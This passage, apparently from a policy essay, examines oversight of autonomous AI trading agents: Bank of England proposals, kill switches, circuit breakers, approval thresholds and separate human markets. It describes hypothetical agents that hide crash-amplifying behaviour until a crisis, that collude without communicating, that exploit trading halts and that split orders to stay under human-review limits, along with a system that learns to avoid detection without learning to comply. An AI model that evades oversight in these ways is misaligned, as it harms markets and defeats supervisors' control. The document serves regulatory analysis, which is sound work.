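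Letting applicants appeal works only if the lender explains a refusal well enough for the applicant to spot a mistake. People who are short of time or confidence may not appeal even when they have a good case, so a lender would still need to check some refusals at random.

The argument that people are needed to handle unforeseen events has weaker support. At Citigroup in 2021, staff stopped a runaway order after a bug had disabled the automatic checks, so people can be a useful backup. But the history of financial crises gives little reason to assume that they will usually recognise a new danger in time. They can more reliably stop a system that is visibly causing harm, even if nobody yet knows why.

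### The Bank of England looks beyond the individual firm

In 2024 Hall proposed controls that included a kill switch for each trading algorithm, but he also worried about dangers that a firm's own supervisor might not see. He illustrated them with two imaginary neural networks. "Val" finds mispriced shares so well that investors move their money to similar programs, and the market becomes less varied. "Flo" studies other traders' behaviour and learns that it earns the most during turmoil. Flo's manager would see a profitable, well-behaved program on an ordinary day, and its tendency to make a market fall worse would appear only in a crisis.

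Programs like Flo might also learn to collude without communicating. Suppose two of them sell the same product at a margin of 4 cents and share the customers equally, so each earns an average of 2 cents per sale. One could cut its margin to 3 cents and win the next customer, but the other would then drop to 1 cent, and both would earn an average of half a cent per sale from then on. Over ten sales, each program earns 20 cents if both keep the high margin, while a program that undercuts at the start earns 7.5 cents. Programs can learn this by trial and error. Hall cites simulations in which trading programs earned almost as much as a cartel would.

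A supervisor who reads one program's records would find no agreement and no message to the other side. Brunnermeier therefore suggests making firms liable for the outcome and requiring them to prove their innocence. Investigators would not have to look for intent, but the rule could also punish firms whose prices move together for ordinary reasons, such as a common rise in costs. He also suggests frequent auctions and less detailed public price data, which would make it harder for programs to detect and punish a rival that undercuts them.

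After Hall's reassurance to Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025, the committee criticised the Bank of England for taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. It told the committee in April 2026 that it was running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* warned that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms made more use of advanced AI.

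The clearest change came in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026 by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden (2026) told central bankers that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". This applied to payments as well as trading. For example, if someone asks an agent to keep the fridge full, having to approve each purchase would defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

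Breeden called for more sophisticated governance and accountability, not for removing people altogether, and she noted that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she also asked whether the authorities can observe and contain what the models do together, beyond whether each firm can use its own models well. A human in the loop at every firm would not be enough for that, because each supervisor might reasonably approve a sale without knowing that a hundred others were doing the same.

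The Bank is studying this with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. In Project Logos, they observe language-model agents in a simulated financial market to find out which design features lead to herding. If agents built on different models sold together just as often as copies of one model, requiring firms to use different models would do little to reduce herding. As with any test of AI agents, the results may not carry over to live trading or to the next version of a model.

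She also raised the possibility of building public goals into the agents. Hall had made a related suggestion in 2024, to train trading systems on the regulators' rule book and keep reinforcing it so that they don't forget it. He added that firms would have to test whether a system had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. This moves the expert's work from the trading desk to training and testing the model.

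*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. That month Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). He had described largely the same dangers in 2024, when he stressed that he was not yet seeing them in the market.

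### Halting the market

Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents would need new safeguards similar to circuit breakers. Existing circuit breakers have a known side effect that economists call the magnet effect, in which traders may rush to sell before a halt locks them in.

Suppose a fund has to raise cash today. Selling at once would cost it 1% of the value of its shares. If it waits and a trading halt prevents it from selling, raising the money another way will cost 4%. Waiting makes sense only while the chance of a halt is below 25%. As the market falls towards the threshold that triggers a halt, that chance rises and the fund sells. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund a reason to sell too.

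In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index had fallen by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four days. The second time, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and the authorities then suspended the system.

The Chinese sell-off is consistent with the magnet effect but does not prove it. A ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire that week, which gave others a separate reason to sell. China's thresholds were also unusually close together. In March 2020 the American market hit its first threshold, a 7% fall, on four days but never reached the second, at 13%. The pandemic and the Chinese sell-off were very different events, but the comparison suggests that exchanges should leave a wide gap between the fall that triggers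 a pause and the fall that closes the market.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect more systematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and their market data support this. They also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

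Brunnermeier suggests that AI agents could exploit halts by pushing the price to the threshold that triggers a halt, to freeze out rivals, or by taking positions before the auction that restarts trading. He accepts that halts have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening and letting slower buyers enter the market. Letting slower buyers in may matter more, judging by the May 2010 pause, which lasted five seconds.

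### Switching off the machines

A kill switch for a whole market would be far more disruptive than one for a single firm. Brunnermeier objects that a market-wide switch would leave hedges half finished, trigger demands for extra collateral and remove most of the market's liquidity, because algorithms supply it.

In a hypothetical order book, buyers have posted bids for 10,000 shares within 1% of the current price, and trading programs placed the bids for 8,000 of those shares. Selling 3,000 shares moves the price by less than 1%. If the authorities switch the programs off, bids for only 2,000 shares remain in that range, so the same sale uses them all up and the price falls by more than 1%. A fund that needs to sell that afternoon may be worse off than if the faulty programs had kept running.

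The objection is much weaker for a single firm, because other firms can continue to supply liquidity. It is also weaker if the switch stops programs from taking on new risk but lets them close existing positions. EU firms must already be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. However, a malfunctioning program may not be able to close its positions sensibly, and someone would have to decide quickly which programs to trust.

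The authorities would also have to decide when to use the switch. They would face the same problem as Knight's managers, but a false alarm would do much more harm, and they might hesitate until most of the damage was done.

### Approval above a threshold

A firm could let an agent handle small trades by itself and require a person to approve large ones. Brunnermeier sees a dilemma in setting the limit. If the firm asks for approval too rarely, the agent acts unchecked when it matters, and if it asks too often, people approve everything without looking.

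Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 trades a day, of which 20 exceed €1 million and 300 exceed €100,000. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer would have 24 minutes for each trade if the threshold for review were €1 million, but only about a minute and a half if it were €100,000. The higher threshold gives her time to think, but an agent could get around it by splitting a €3 million purchase into four orders of €750,000. This could happen without intent. If small orders go through faster and earn more, a program that learns from results may start to place more of them, much as the car lender's underwriters often stayed just below the limit for special approval. The firm should therefore apply the threshold to the agent's total position over a day or a week as well as to each order.

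Firms may find it hard to tell whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. The EDPS cites an audit of a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could be blind trust, but a perfect reviewer would also agree with the system 95% of the time if it were right that often. Planted errors would help firms distinguish blind trust from careful review, because a careful reviewer would reject most of them.

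Brunnermeier's deeper objection is that someone who cannot understand an agent's decision approves it blindly, so the rule restores liability without restoring control. This goes too far, because a reviewer can see that an order is a thousand times larger than usual, or is for shares in a company that went bankrupt yesterday, without understanding the model. Her approval gives the firm control over errors she can recognise without the model's reasons, but little control over an unwise trade that looks ordinary.

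### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier considers separate markets a key structural response to these problems. One would handle simple orders slowly, and the other would be open to fast AI agents. If the agents failed, people could still trade. A kill switch would be more credible, because the authorities could move essential trading to the slower market while the fast one was closed. People would also keep their skills through regular use, which Bainbridge wanted for plant operators.

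The evidence from the closed New York trading floor supports mixing people and machines at least as much as separating them, because the floor traders had worked in the same market as the algorithms.

Brunnermeier's two markets would also be hard to keep separate. A person might place each order by hand while following an AI's advice exactly. If any traders can use both markets, a crash in one could spread to the other, as happened between futures and shares in May 2010. Barring traders from using both may leave the same share with two very different prices.

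The other difficulty is that trading would cost more in the slow market. Suppose the gap between the best bid and the best offer is 2 cents in the fast market and 10 cents in the slow one. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them pays about €20 in the first and €100 in the second. Most investors would choose the fast market on an ordinary day, and the slow one would have few traders left when a crisis came. The authorities would have to subsidise it or require some firms to trade there. Brunnermeier accepts that a human market would sacrifice some efficiency in normal times, and he leaves open how to keep it running without losing too much liquidity.

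A cheaper first step would be to find out how much people can still do without the machines. Brunnermeier wants central banks to add a scenario to their stress tests in which a widely used AI model fails, is attacked or suddenly becomes unavailable. Banks would have to show that they could switch to another model, return to an older one and keep their essential services running. If a test also required staff to price and trade a small portfolio by hand for a day, the authorities would learn whether there are enough capable traders to make a human market worth its cost.
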